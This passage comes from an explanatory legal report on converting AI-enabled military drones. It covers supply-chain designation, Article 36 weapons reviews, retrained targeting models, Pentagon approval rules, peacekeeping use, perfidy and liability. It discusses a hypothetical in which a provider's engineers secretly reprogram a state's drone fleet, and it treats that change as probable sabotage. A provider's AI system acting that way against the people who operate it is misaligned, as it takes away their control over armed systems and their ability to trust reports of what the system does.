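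If the provider's contract prohibits autonomous strikes but its software does not prevent them, Lin's reasoning would protect the company from a designation under section 3252, because it has only taken an open position on a contract. The outcome under section 4713 is less certain. The majority relied partly on restrictions that Anthropic had built into Claude, so a provider whose limit is only in its contract could argue that it has manipulated nothing. The department could reply that a company with the signing key might enforce the limit later.

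If the provider instead announces an update that blocks weapon release, its conduct fits the majority's definitions closely, because it would be controlling the product to decline a use. Henderson would probably disagree, since the company would have deceived nobody, although it might still have broken its contract.

The government would have its easiest case if the provider secretly converted the fleet to aid work. Lin and Henderson thought Congress had this kind of covert change to a weapon in mind. The engineers could argue that they were not "adversaries" and meant no harm, but a court would probably treat secretly disabling a state's weapons as sabotage or subversion, whatever the motive.

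A designation excludes a supplier from contracts and systems, but it does not give the government the source code or signing keys, so it would not put the fleet back under the state's control. If the ministry in the example had 180 days to remove the provider's software, it would have to ground the drones unless it had a tested replacement by then. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move away from Claude, but a provider that had secretly changed the fleet might be much less cooperative.

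Neither court decided whether the government could use the Defense Production Act to make a company remove its limits, because Hegseth chose the designation instead. They also did not rule on whether Claude is reliable enough for autonomous weapons, or whether a private company should set such limits.

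## Does a changed drone need a new legal review and a new approval?

A ministry that has the code, the signing key and a cooperative provider may still need its lawyers and senior officials to clear a changed drone before anyone flies it. A weapons review assesses whether international law allows a state to use a weapon. An approval is a decision by officials or commanders that the armed forces may develop the weapon or put it into service. They can reject a lawful weapon, perhaps because it is unreliable or costs too much.

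### What Article 36 requires

The main rule on weapons reviews is Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that added to the Geneva Conventions. Whenever a state that has joined the protocol studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare, in peacetime or war, it must determine "whether its employment would, in some or all circumstances, be prohibited" by the protocol or any other international rule that binds the state.

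More than 170 states have joined the protocol, but in 2019 one writer counted fewer than 20 countries known to carry out reviews. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, concludes that many members probably do not meet the obligation. States usually keep their reviews secret, so outsiders cannot easily check.

Article 36 leaves the form of the review to each state. A standing committee, a single official, or a commander with a legal adviser can do it, provided they have the expertise. The reviewers must consider every international rule that applies to the state, including human rights and environmental law. They judge the weapon's normal or expected use, not every possible misuse. They don't have to decide whether the weapon is ethical, efficient or worth the money.

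Reviewers can also approve a weapon with conditions. Buchan imagines an uncrewed vehicle, armed with a machine gun, that can distinguish soldiers from civilians well at low speed, on firm ground and in good weather, but much less well at high speed in a storm. The reviewer could give commanders a checklist of conditions for using it. If engineers cannot show that an AI system is predictable and secure, the reviewer might restrict it to defence, to stable surroundings or to direct human control, or refuse to approve it.

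A state that buys a weapon must review it itself and cannot rely on a legal opinion from the manufacturer or another government. The same would apply to a state that accepts an armed drone as a gift.

The United States and Israel are the only states outside the protocol that Buchan identifies as carrying out reviews. The United States does so as policy and denies that Article 36 reflects customary law, the unwritten rules that bind all states. Buchan finds a narrower obligation in the Geneva Conventions, which require states to respect the law of war and ensure that others respect it. In Buchan's view, states must therefore review a weapon before troops use it, but only against the law of war and not from the earliest stage of research.

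According to *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, a Lieber Institute article by two US Army officers, American reviewers mainly check whether a weapon is designed to cause unnecessary suffering, whether it is inherently indiscriminate, and whether it belongs to a prohibited category. If it passes, they consider limits on its use, training and rules of engagement.

### Which parts of a drone network fall under review

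In a legal review, a weapon is something people can use to attack. Many states review the whole weapon system, including sensors and software that are integral to the attack. Buchan counts Israel's Iron Dome, which intercepts rockets, as one system because it goes from spotting a rocket to firing at it without interruption.

Article 36 also covers "means" of warfare, such as equipment that is not itself a weapon but directly affects a force's ability to attack. Buchan quotes a test from SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms and conflict, under which a surveillance system needs review if it collects and processes information used in targeting. Software that only maps terrain or helps an aircraft navigate does not need review. A "method" is a general way of using weapons, such as attacking with swarms of drones.

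A legal review of the hypothetical fleet of 200 drones would cover the missiles, the firing software and the recognition model that marks targets, but not the route maps. The United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems, not other means and methods of warfare, so an American review might leave out a separate program that searches video for possible targets.

*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research centre CSIS, argues that software that combines sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. On that view, an update to a provider's server could change a weapon even if nobody touched a drone.

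### When an update makes a weapon "new"

Article 36 does not define "new". Lawyers agree that it covers a completely novel weapon, but they draw the line for modified ones in different places. Retraining the fleet's recognition model is a useful test because it leaves the aircraft and missiles exactly as they were:

| Who | What calls for a new review | Would retraining the model count? |
|---|---|---|
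| International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) | A change that alters the weapon's function, or any modification after it has passed a review | Yes, on a literal reading |
| United Kingdom | Any change in a system's use or capability | Yes, if the drone can do something new or does a different job |
| US Army | A change by soldiers that substantially alters the intended use or expected effects | Only if the use or effects change substantially |
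| Buchan | A material change, judged case by case | It depends on how the drone behaves afterwards |
| Australia | Review of autonomous weapons continues throughout their service | Yes, as part of the continuing review |

The ICRC's wording comes from its 2006 guide to weapons reviews. Taken literally, it would require a review even for fitting a lighter wing. Buchan gives a similar example, an AI-enabled drone made smaller and lighter to save fuel, and sees no need to review it again. But Buchan would require a review if software that only defends a state's own computer networks were modified to pursue attackers into theirs. These examples are helpful for conversion because in both, the need for a review depends on what the system does, not on how much of its code changes.

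A drone may also need a new review when it is used in a new setting, even if its software stays the same. SIPRI, quoted by Buchan, points out that a weapon may be lawful in one context and unlawful in another, so the review must consider where the state intends to use it. If a reviewer cleared the 200 drones for open desert and the army then sends them to patrol a city, the original conclusion may no longer hold. The British test deals with this most clearly because it covers changes of use.

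Buchan argues that a state that accepts a new treaty on autonomous weapons has to review the affected weapons again, even if they have not changed.

### Tyres on tanks

The Lieber Institute article describes a harder case, which officers, lawyers and engineers discussed at a symposium in May 2025. An enemy puts tyres on its tanks, and the sensors of an autonomous weapon no longer recognise the tanks as military targets, so engineers have to update the software. The enemy will soon try something else, and the army may need each update within hours.

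This change may need a new review, even though the weapon fires the same missile at the same kind of target and the engineers are only restoring what it could do before. A model that has learned to recognise tanks with tyres on them might also start to mark a farm trailer loaded with old tyres, or a lorry on its way to a scrapyard.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the drones see 10,000 objects, of which 20 are tanks. Without tyres on the tanks, the original model finds 18 of them and wrongly flags 1% of the other objects, about 100. With tyres on the tanks, it finds only 4. The retrained model finds 17 but wrongly flags 2% of the other objects, about 200. A report that detection is "restored" would be accurate, but the drones would also wrongly mark twice as many objects as targets as they did before the tyres were added. Under the US Army's rule, that doubling might well be a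 substantial change in the weapon's expected effects. Nobody could know about it without testing the update, so the army needs test results before it can decide whether a review is required.

The scenario is hypothetical, but the US military is working on the same problem. Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, describes an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), a congressional watchdog, whose survey included weapons meant to defeat camouflage and recognise targets. Officials told the GAO that AI projects do not always closely follow the Pentagon's own AI guidelines. Those guidelines are separate from weapons reviews, so the finding does not mean that lawyers missed any reviews, but it is a reason not to assume that every check set out in policy takes place.

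### Ways to review changes faster

A single office in Washington reviews weapons for the US Army. The Lieber Institute article describes it as a single point of failure that cannot keep up with changes at the front. Two Army officers who want a faster process wrote the article, which offers arguments but no trial results.

Lawyers could approve a range of changes in advance. The article suggests an overarching review of the basic system, after which lawyers at a regional command would check each modification. The review might, for instance, let engineers retrain the model to recognise disguised tanks if false alarms stayed at or below 1% in a fixed set of tests. But an enemy chooses a trick because nobody expected it. Tests that lawyers approved last year may contain no tyre-covered tanks or trailers full of tyres, so a dangerous update could pass them.

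The article also calls for the Army to define a "substantial" change more strictly and decide when retraining requires a new review. A clear threshold would prevent arguments during a battle, but many small updates could get around it. If the rule allowed each update to raise the false-alarm rate by 0.2 percentage points, ten updates could take it from 1% to 3% without a review. The Army could prevent this by comparing every version with the last one that lawyers reviewed, rather than with the previous version. It would still have to choose a number, and a model might stay within that limit on average but perform badly near schools.

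Continuous review would catch gradual changes. In its 2024 guide to weapons reviews, Australia's defence department plans to extend the review of autonomous weapons from their conception through their time in service. Buchan disagrees that Article 36 requires this and would review a weapon again only after a material change. A government with five or six specialist lawyers can't give every weekly update serious attention, and tests show how often a model is right without necessarily showing why. Buchan warns that a good record without a sound technical explanation may be "more luck than judgement". Constant testing is therefore more useful for detecting when lawyers need to review a weapon again than for replacing them.

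Under another proposal in the article, the lawyer attached to a unit would make the first review, with final approval higher up as the weapon matures. That lawyer is close to the fighting and can see how soldiers use the weapon. But Buchan doubts that commanders and their advisers will always have the technical knowledge to assess complex AI, or be able to reach engineers who do. They may also lack expertise in human rights law. The Army officers would also use AI to sort urgent cases from routine ones, which could save time if somebody regularly checked the cases it marked as routine.

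For updates that counter a new disguise, such as tyres on tanks, limited advance approval combined with automatic comparison with the last reviewed version looks the most workable, because these are small changes and the drone keeps the same job. Converting a drone to aid work is a much bigger change. There is also less reason to hurry the legal review, since an operation such as flood relief rarely faces an enemy who keeps changing disguises.

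### Removing the missiles and putting them back

Few published rules mention conversion to peaceful work, so the likely answers have to come from the general tests:

| Change to the 200 drones | New weapons review? |
|---|---|
| Missiles stay on, and new orders send the drones to look for flood survivors | Yes on the British wording, doubtful under the US Army's rule |
| Missiles stay on, and software blocks them from firing | Advisable, because the weapon's controls have changed |
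| Missiles come off, and the video goes only to rescuers | Probably not |
| Missiles come off, and the video goes to officers who choose targets | Yes in a state that reviews means of warfare, if the original review did not cover this use |
| Missiles go back on, with the software and uses that lawyers reviewed | Probably not |
| Missiles go back on, with the flood-search software | Yes |

A disarmed drone usually no longer needs review as a weapon, because nobody can use it to attack in the ordinary way. But it may still be a means of warfare. If a drone watching a ceasefire line passes the positions of enemy guns to its own army's artillery, it is helping that army to attack, even though it is unarmed. Who receives the drone's images can therefore matter more to a reviewer than whether it carries missiles.

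Blocking a drone's weapons in software is a weaker argument against a new legal review than removing them. Reviewers judge expected use, so a ministry could argue that it does not expect the drones to fire. But if its plans include lifting the block in an emergency, firing is still an expected use, and the lawyers would want to know who can lift the block and what the drone would then treat as a target.

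Rearming a drone does not automatically require a new review under Article 36. If crews refit the same missiles, reload the exact software that lawyers reviewed and return the drone to the same kind of mission, the weapon is not materially new. Reloading the old version may be hard in practice, because it might contain a security flaw that the provider has since fixed, and the drone might block its installation. A patched version is modified, but a small patch that doesn't affect targeting would probably not be a material change.

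Keeping the flood software is much riskier, because its alert threshold is set for searches and is far too low for strikes. The US Army's rule would call for a new review because the intended use and expected effects have both changed substantially since the last one. Before converting the fleet, a careful ministry would record which version had been reviewed, and it would require written legal clearance before any missile was refitted.

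These steps work only if lawyers review an update before it is installed on the drones. A provider that can install new software without the ministry's consent could put an unreviewed weapon into service overnight. The state would still be responsible for reviewing the weapon, because the provider's own legal opinion doesn't satisfy Article 36.

### A move to police work

Article 36 covers warfare, so a government does not seem to need a weapons review merely to send the drones to watch crowds or help police search for a suspect. The rule is clearer when the change goes the other way. Buchan writes that when a state studies a system for law enforcement, the duty to review it begins once the state identifies a military use.

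The old review would not settle whether police may use the drone. In an armed conflict, soldiers can lawfully attack an enemy fighter who is not threatening anyone. Police officers work under human rights law, and UN principles adopted in 1990 allow intentional lethal force only when it is strictly unavoidable to protect life. A missile that passed review for battle would therefore be unlawful in almost any police operation, and its blast may also kill people nearby.

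Unarmed drones raise questions of privacy, because a camera that can follow a military convoy can also follow everyone leaving a demonstration. Buchan notes that the European Court of Human Rights applies a strict eight-part test to mass surveillance by the states under its authority. A military reviewer might have considered privacy abroad during a war but not the daily observation of the state's own citizens.

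Human rights treaties contain no close equivalent of Article 36 for police equipment. But in 2018 the UN Human Rights Committee wrote that states must consider the right to life when they deploy or use existing weapons as well as when they adopt new ones. A state should therefore check an armed drone again before giving it to the police, even if its software has not changed. For an unarmed drone, it should at least settle who may order flights, what the cameras may record and when the recordings must be deleted.

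### The Pentagon's approval procedure

The United States adds a policy approval for some autonomous weapons under Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense reissued on 25 January 2023. According to CSIS, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. The update was due by 3 September, but IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), a news agency report, stated that the Pentagon had not released it by late September. The steps below therefore come from the 2023 text, which was still the public version at that point.

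An autonomous weapon normally goes through these stages:

1. Before formal development, it needs approval from three senior officials: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.
2. Engineers develop and test the weapon, and military lawyers review it.
3. Before the armed forces put it into service, it needs approval again. The under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the research official, and the other two remain.

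The officials consider whether commanders and operators can exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force, and whether the weapon will work as intended against a realistic enemy. Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 revision of the directive added a flowchart of go/no-go decisions and a working group to guide officials through them, but set no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons.

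Weapons that do not need this senior approval include semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected, and some supervised weapons that defend bases, vehicles or other drones against incoming objects. An interceptor that protects a ceasefire monitor's base from attack drones could be exempt if a person supervised it. The invented fleet would also be exempt in its original form because its crew approves every attack. It would still need a legal review because a separate Pentagon directive requires one for every new or modified weapon.

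The directive requires new senior approval for a modified version of an approved autonomous weapon if it differs substantially from the approved one. Officials consider changes to the algorithms, mission, surroundings, intended targets and possible enemy countermeasures. The tyres scenario fits this list almost exactly, because engineers change the algorithm in response to an enemy countermeasure. But officials must still judge what counts as "substantially" different, much as lawyers must judge what counts as a "new" weapon.

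Converting the fleet to unarmed flood work takes it outside the directive. If the ministry later rearmed the drones and let them choose their own targets, they would count as autonomous weapons under the American procedure and would need senior approval both before development and before service. They would lose the exemption they had when a crew approved every shot. That exemption depends on the label "semi-autonomous", which is one reason Just Security has called for tighter definitions in the updated directive.

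The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior approvals for urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the Pentagon to limit such waivers and make its reviews transparent. It also noted that the directive does not apply to the CIA, which has flown armed drones. Legislative text published by the Emerging Technology Observatory, a research project that tracks AI policy, would require the defense secretary to tell Congress about each waiver within 30 days after the Pentagon grants it, giving the reason and expected duration. The text would also cover any successor to the directive.

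### How Australia differs

Australia must review new weapons because it has joined the treaty Additional Protocol I. Its guide lets a reviewer find a weapon generally lawful but attach "employment considerations" that commanders must follow. If the Australian military converted an autonomous armed drone and later rearmed it, lawyers could check each change against those considerations as part of one continuing review. The American system depends more on somebody noticing that a change is substantial and sending the weapon back to lawyers or senior officials.

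The United States has a more demanding political check than Australia, because three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon at each of two stages. But that check is easier to remove than Australia's treaty obligation. A president can order the Pentagon to rewrite its directive in 90 days, and a deputy secretary can waive the approvals for a particular weapon. An Australian government could change its guide just as easily, but it would still have to carry out the reviews that Article 36 requires unless it left the treaty.

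## What law governs a converted drone on a mission, and who answers for harm?

Besides a weapons review and domestic approval, flying a converted drone for a peace mission abroad requires a mandate, the host government's consent, access to its airspace and an agreement between the mission and the state lending the aircraft. The rules on force and markings depend on what the drone is doing and for whom. If it injures someone, that person may be unable to sue the body most willing to accept responsibility.

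### Four permissions for one flight

| Permission | Who gives it | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Usually the UN Security Council | What the mission is for and when it may use force |
| Consent | The host government and, where possible, the other parties to the conflict | Whether the mission and its drones may be in the country |
| Airspace clearance | The host's civil aviation authority and the mission's own aviation staff | Where, when and how high each drone may fly |
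| Lending agreement | The state that owns the drones | Who flies them, for which tasks, and who deals with claims |

The country that exported the drones may have to agree as well.

The Security Council sets up a mission by resolution, under either Chapter VI of the UN Charter (peaceful settlement of disputes) or Chapter VII (threats to peace). Mandates seldom list equipment, but governments have found drones sensitive enough to want a say in their use. According to *When Drones Become UN Peacekeeping Staple* (Yekple, 2023), the Council permitted them for the Congo mission in January 2013 and then authorised them in Resolution 2098. The UN argued that drones would help its troops track armed groups and weapons shipments.

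A host government can still refuse drones. In 2015 the UN Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, requested unarmed drones for the mission in South Sudan. An article in Small Wars Journal reports that South Sudan vehemently opposed them, saying it did not need them and that they might photograph its military facilities. Borrowed military drones with better cameras would have strengthened the second objection. Under Chapter VII the Council can legally act without a government's consent, but a peacekeeping mission depends on its host for runways, fuel and safe roads.

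Consent here means the government's consent, but Puig Larrauri and Meier point out that aid organisations use the word for the agreement of the people being filmed. No mission can ask everyone it films, so they recommend making flights visible, explaining what happens to the pictures and listening to complaints.

The United Nations' *Rules and Regulations for Unmanned Aircraft Systems* treats every drone as an aircraft. Its detailed rules cover the smallest models, and a Reaper-sized drone would presumably face stricter ones. Each operation must comply with UN rules, international aviation guidelines, the host's laws and the mission's own agreements. Every flight needs advance approval, a named remote pilot is responsible for its safety, and the head of mission has overall responsibility. UN staff inspect the drones within a month of their arrival and then at least every six months. A software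 provider could send several updates between inspections, so a mission that borrows converted drones should require an extra inspection after each update.

The lending agreement, which the UN calls a memorandum of understanding, sets out what the state supplies. It should also name the person who may approve an update. Without that clause, the state and the UN could each believe the other had checked the new software, and after an accident their lawyers would argue over who controlled the software.

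### What "defence of the mandate" asks of a machine

Under the three principles of UN peacekeeping, the main parties to the conflict consent to the mission, the mission carries out its mandate impartially, and its members use force only in self-defence or in defence of the mandate. An impartial mission applies the same rules to both sides and may act against whichever side breaks them, whereas a neutral organisation, such as the Red Cross, takes no side and uses no force. The Congo mission's intervention brigade is an exception to the limit on force, because the Security Council authorised it in 2013 to take the offensive against armed groups.

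Defence of the mandate can include protecting civilians and keeping a road open for aid. Suppose an armed drone is escorting a food convoy when six men with rifles block the road. They might be rebels, the host government's police or villagers guarding against rebels. Before firing, a peacekeeper would have to conclude that the men were using or about to use force to stop the mission's work, that the mission's rules of engagement allowed them to fire, and that no milder step would be enough. For example, the convoy could radio ahead, warn the men, wait or take another road.

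A drone's camera can show how many rifles a group carries, but Puig Larrauri and Meier write that drones "cannot detect intent". They were discussing only surveillance, where mistakes do less harm than in the use of force. Programmers can build in prohibitions, such as never firing near a school, but a person who knows the mandate, the local armed groups and the two sides' latest agreements must decide whether force is justified.

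The case for self-defence is also weaker when nobody is on board. A soldier under fire may shoot to save a life, but a crew that fires back from a drone is killing people to save a machine that can usually fly away. Rules of engagement may allow peacekeepers to protect UN property, but lethal force to protect a drone would be hard to justify. UN missions have flown unarmed drones, so none of this has been tested.

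### Force in war and in policing

A mission may move between two sets of rules in the same week. The law of armed conflict applies when its troops take part in the fighting. When they control a crowd or arrest a suspect, the stricter standards of policing apply:

| | Armed conflict | Policing |
|---|---|---|
| Who may face lethal force | Enemy fighters, and civilians while they take a direct part in the fighting | Only somebody who threatens life, as a last resort |
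| Who is safe from it | Anyone who surrenders, is a prisoner or is too badly hurt to fight | Everyone else, including an armed person who threatens nobody |
| Warning | Before an attack that may affect civilians, if circumstances permit | Before firing, unless a warning would put someone at serious risk |
| Meaning of "proportionate" | Expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the military advantage | The force must fit the danger that the person poses |

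Suppose a drone's crew sees an enemy fighter asleep in a lorry, with two civilians beside it. The law of armed conflict allows the crew to attack him if the expected harm to the civilians is not excessive, but the rules for policing do not. A recognition model would produce the same alert under either set of rules.

Limits suited to war are therefore too loose for a converted drone in most peacekeeping. A sensible mission would make the policing rule the default and let only a named commander, with legal advice, relax it for a particular operation. The choice also affects the mission's safety. While peacekeepers stay out of the fighting, they have the same protection as civilians, and deliberately attacking them or their equipment is a war crime. If they join the fighting, the other side may lawfully attack them for as long as they take part.

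### Neutrality and the red cross

When the Congo mission offered to share its drone pictures, a group of aid organisations working in the Kivu provinces objected that this could blur the line between soldiers and aid workers and compromise their neutrality. Puig Larrauri and Meier add that practice was less strict. In Goma, the UN's own World Food Programme asked the mission to check roads with one of its drones.

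The UN's humanitarian coordination office concluded that special markings on drones work well after natural disasters but probably cannot overcome people's fears in a conflict. In Mali, Dutch peacekeepers flew unarmed drones that were not white, while France had two armed Reapers there for a separate operation.

The red cross, red crescent and red crystal mark medical staff, buildings and transport that a party to the conflict has recognised and authorised. Gillard (2026), in *Addressing the crisis of medical care in armed conflict*, explains that protection comes from the law, not the emblem, which helps fighters recognise what they must not attack. Medical teams may leave the emblem off, as Danish forces in Afghanistan once advised their medical staff to do because the Taliban were attacking them.

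A drone that delivers food or maps roads therefore cannot display a red cross just because its work is humanitarian. A drone that carries blood or wounded people may qualify, but ICRC's *Additional Protocol I of 1977* (1977) sets strict conditions for medical aircraft. They may carry no weapons except light arms for the medical staff's defence and small arms taken from the wounded. They may not gather or send intelligence, or carry equipment intended for it. They need the enemy's prior agreement to fly over enemy territory, and also to search for wounded people there or near the front.

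Those conditions rule out most quick conversions. Removing the missiles is not enough if the drone keeps a camera built to find targets, because an inspector could reasonably call the camera intelligence equipment. Engineers would have to replace it with one meant only for navigation. Search software may be useful after a flood, but using it near a front line requires the other side's permission.

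The treaty also lets the enemy order a medical aircraft to land for inspection. Its drafters were thinking of a pilot who could hear the order. A drone that has lost its radio link cannot obey such an order, so the two armies should agree on where it will go.

Medical drones could also create duties towards enemy wounded. *An Ethical Consideration of Medical Drones in Wartime* notes that armies often leave them behind because collecting them is too dangerous. That excuse becomes weaker if a drone can fetch a casualty without risking stretcher-bearers.

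### When a false marking becomes perfidy

Article 38 of the protocol prohibits improper use of the protective emblems and any use of the UN emblem without the UN's permission. Article 37 covers a worse act, perfidy, which is killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by inviting their trust in a legal protection with the intent to betray that trust. Camouflage and decoys are lawful because they do not exploit such trust.

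| What the drone does | Misuse of an emblem? | Perfidy? |
|---|---|---|
| Carries only blood under an authorised red cross | No | No |
| Maps roads for food lorries under a red cross | Yes, because the work is not medical | No |
| Moves ammunition under a red cross | Yes | No, if the aim is only to move it |
| Films guns under a red cross so that artillery can shell the crews | Yes | Arguable, because a different weapon kills them |
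| Approaches soldiers under a red cross and shoots them | Yes | Yes |
| Flies in UN markings without the UN's permission | Yes | Only if somebody uses the disguise to kill, injure or capture |

The row on ammunition is based on Gillard, who writes that hiding or moving weapons under the emblem is not perfidy. States must prosecute perfidious use of the emblem that causes death or serious injury, because it is a grave breach of the protocol. The International Criminal Court can also try people for improper use of the emblem in an international conflict, if that use serves a combat purpose and causes death or serious injury.

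Perfidy requires intent to betray trust, so an update that accidentally restored an attack function on a drone with a red cross would not meet the definition. A commander who knew that the drone could fire, sent it towards enemy soldiers under the emblem and ordered it to attack would clearly commit the offence. Because software can be changed quickly, such an attack would be easy to carry out, which is a good reason to allow medical markings only on drones with no weapon mounts.

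A good motive does not by itself make an operation lawful. In July 2008 Colombian soldiers posing as aid workers landed by helicopter, freed 15 hostages from the FARC rebels and captured two of their guards. One soldier wore a red cross emblem, which was improper use, and President Álvaro Uribe later apologised for it. Whether the operation was also perfidy depends partly on whether the ban covers capture. CCDCOE's *Perfidy and ruses of war*, from a NATO-linked cyber defence centre, contrasts the American military's legal manual, which prohibits perfidy to kill or wound, with the ICRC's reading of customary law, which adds capture. According to *The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law*, the customary ban applies in civil wars as well as wars between states.

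Gillard warns that if a force regularly moves weapons or fighters in medical vehicles, the other side will probably distrust the whole fleet and search or delay it. Lawyers disagree on how medical services regain protection after losing it. Some think the authorities must formally approve them again, and Gillard suggests that a neutral third party could certify that the abuse has stopped. For drones, that third party would have to inspect the software as well as the cargo bay.

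### Is a disarmed drone still a lawful target?

During a war, each side may attack only military objectives. Under Article 52 of the protocol, an object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying or capturing it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. "Purpose" means intended future use.

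Suppose one side in a war removes the missiles from its drones and uses the drones to look for flood survivors. Its army still owns the drones, the missile racks are still under the wings, and a crew could refit the missiles overnight.

On one reading, the drones remain lawful targets because they are military equipment by nature, like a tank towing cars out of a flood. Destroying them would prevent later attacks. An enemy gunner has no way to check that the firing software is off. And if relief work made drones immune from attack, an army could protect its whole fleet by announcing a relief operation whenever it needed a pause.

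On the other reading, the drones are protected from attack as long as they do only relief work. They contribute nothing to the fighting now, and the possibility of rearming them does not amount to a plan to do so. Similarly, a lorry is not a target just because it could quickly be converted to military use, as almost any lorry could.

The argument that converted drones may lawfully be attacked is stronger while the army keeps them. Many lawyers treat military equipment as a target by its nature, whatever its current use, and the treaty's presumption in cases of doubt protects only objects normally used for civilian purposes. The argument for protecting the drones from attack becomes much stronger if the state gives them to a civilian agency or a UN mission outside the conflict, removes the weapon racks and lets the other side inspect them. A change made only in software adds little, because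 the enemy cannot see it and the owner can undo it. Even a lawful attack must respect the limits on harm to civilians, including those a falling drone might hit.

Small drones make recognition even harder. The ICRC (2022) noted that the consumer models flying over Ukraine often looked the same as those journalists and ceasefire monitors had used there for years, and asked how anyone could tell them apart in the air.

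### A crash after an update

Suppose the state from the earlier example lends 20 of its 200 drones, without missiles, to a UN mission monitoring a ceasefire. The state's crews fly them, and the UN's force commander chooses the routes. On Monday the software provider releases an update to fix the video link, and the state's defence ministry tells the crews to install it. The update accidentally switches an old attack routine back on. On Tuesday a drone loses its radio link, dives towards a lorry it had been following and crashes into a roadside market, injuring 12 people.

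The market crash is invented, but an unarmed Belgian drone serving with the UN crashed in Congo in 2006 and killed someone. The market crash is probably not legally an "attack", because the protocol defines attacks as acts of violence against an adversary and nobody intended any violence. The injured would rely mainly on human rights law and ordinary negligence law.

### Whose act was it?

A state or an international organisation answers for conduct that the law attributes to it and that breaks one of its legal obligations. The usual test for lent troops comes from articles that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2011. When a state lends forces to the UN, their conduct counts as the UN's if the UN exercises "effective control over that conduct". The articles are not a treaty, but courts use them.

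The test applies to each act separately. The UN controlled the drone's route, but the ministry ordered the update. The act looks like the UN's if a court treats the flight as the cause of the injuries, and like the state's if it treats the installation of untested software as the cause. The UN generally accepts responsibility towards outsiders for what its peacekeepers do, because it claims command over them. The lending state keeps the power to discipline its soldiers and bring them home.

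In Behrami (2007), the European Court of Human Rights used a looser test that favoured states. Two boys in Kosovo had found an unexploded cluster bomb in 2000. One died and the other lost his sight. Their family blamed French troops for not clearing or marking the site. The court held that the Security Council had "ultimate authority and control", attributed the relevant conduct to the UN and declined to hear the case. Many lawyers criticised the test because the Council almost never directs what soldiers do on a given day. Under this test, the people in the market would have no claim against the lending state before the court.

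### What the Srebrenica rulings add

Dutch courts later looked much more closely at who gave the orders. In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces captured Srebrenica, an enclave that a Dutch battalion was guarding for the UN, and murdered about 8,000 Muslim men and boys. Some of the victims had taken refuge in the battalion's compound, and the Dutch soldiers had made them leave.

In 2013 the Dutch Supreme Court held the Netherlands responsible for the deaths of three men killed after the fall of Srebrenica: Rizo Mustafić and the father and brother of the UN interpreter Hasan Nuhanović. The government in The Hague had taken part in decisions about the evacuation, so it had effective control over that part of the Dutch UN battalion's conduct. The court added that the same act can be attributed to both a state and the UN. An appeal court had earlier reasoned that, when nobody gave a specific order,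 it also matters who had the power to prevent the act.

In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court ruled on about 350 other men whom the battalion had sent out of the compound. It found the state liable for only 10% of the relatives' losses, because it estimated that the men would have had a 10% chance of survival if the soldiers had let them choose to stay. Dutch judges attributed the battalion's conduct to the UN for the period before the enclave fell, when the UN was still in command.

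These rulings would help the people injured at the market. The ministry gave a direct order to install the update, probably without asking the force commander, and it could have insisted on a test first. These facts are stronger evidence of control than a general power to recall the troops. The state's lawyers would reply that the UN could have grounded the drones until its own inspectors had checked them. Under the Dutch approach, both arguments could be right, and the state and the UN could both be responsible.

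If the provider had instead installed the update without anyone's order, it would be harder to attribute that act to a state, because a private company's act normally counts as a state's only if the company acted on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. The injured could still argue that the state was at fault for lending aircraft that an outsider could change at will.

### Why nobody can sue the UN

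A 1946 convention gives the UN immunity from every form of legal process unless the UN waives it. Relatives of the Srebrenica victims tried to sue both the UN and the Netherlands. The Dutch Supreme Court rejected the claim against the UN in 2012, and the European Court of Human Rights agreed in 2013, even though the relatives had no other way to sue the UN.

The convention also requires the UN to provide some way of settling private claims. The UN's standard agreement with host countries promises a claims commission with an independent chair, but the UN has never set one up. Instead, a board of the mission's own staff considers claims. Under limits the General Assembly adopted in 1998, people normally have six months to apply, and compensation for injury or death cannot exceed $50,000 per person. It covers losses such as medical costs and earnings but not pain and suffering. For 12 people,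 the UN would pay at most $600,000, and probably much less, because the board also considers local levels of compensation.

The UN can refuse claims that arise from "operational necessity", but it would struggle to describe a software fault that way. It can also decide that a claim is not a private one. After peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti in 2010, starting an epidemic that killed about 10,000 people, the UN rejected the victims' claims because considering them would mean reviewing its policies. An American appeals court upheld the UN's immunity in 2016. A single crash looks much more like the road accidents that claims boards routinely handle, so the 12 people would have a better chance. If many lent drones failed at once and victims blamed the UN's whole policy on borrowed software, the UN might reject their claims for the same reason it gave in Haiti.

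After paying compensation, the UN can ask the lending state to reimburse it if the state's personnel were grossly negligent. That could give the ministry a reason to test updates, but it does not raise the limit on what victims receive.

### The commander

Command responsibility is a rule of criminal law. Commanders are guilty if people under their effective control commit war crimes or other international crimes, and they knew or should have known but failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish those crimes. The treaties differ slightly on how much a commander must have known.

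Command responsibility does not apply to the crash in the market, because no subordinate committed a crime. The software is not a subordinate, and the provider's engineers do not report to the force commander. Lawyers sometimes call this a responsibility gap, but it exists for ordinary equipment too, since a commander is not guilty of a war crime just because a lorry's brakes fail.

The position changes if a commander sees the drones malfunction and keeps flying them. If three drones dive at vehicles on Tuesday and the commander launches the rest on Wednesday without finding out why, this might be criminal negligence under the commander's national law. The commander's home country would normally have the sole right to prosecute. A war crime would still be hard to prove because it usually requires intent or knowledge. A crew that deliberately used the fault to hit civilians would be committing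 a war crime, and a commander who learned of it and did nothing could also be guilty.

### The provider

People injured by a converted drone might sue the company that wrote the update. American law matters most here because many drone and software companies are American. It protects some military contractors, but under a ruling this year, that protection is narrower than several lower courts had thought.

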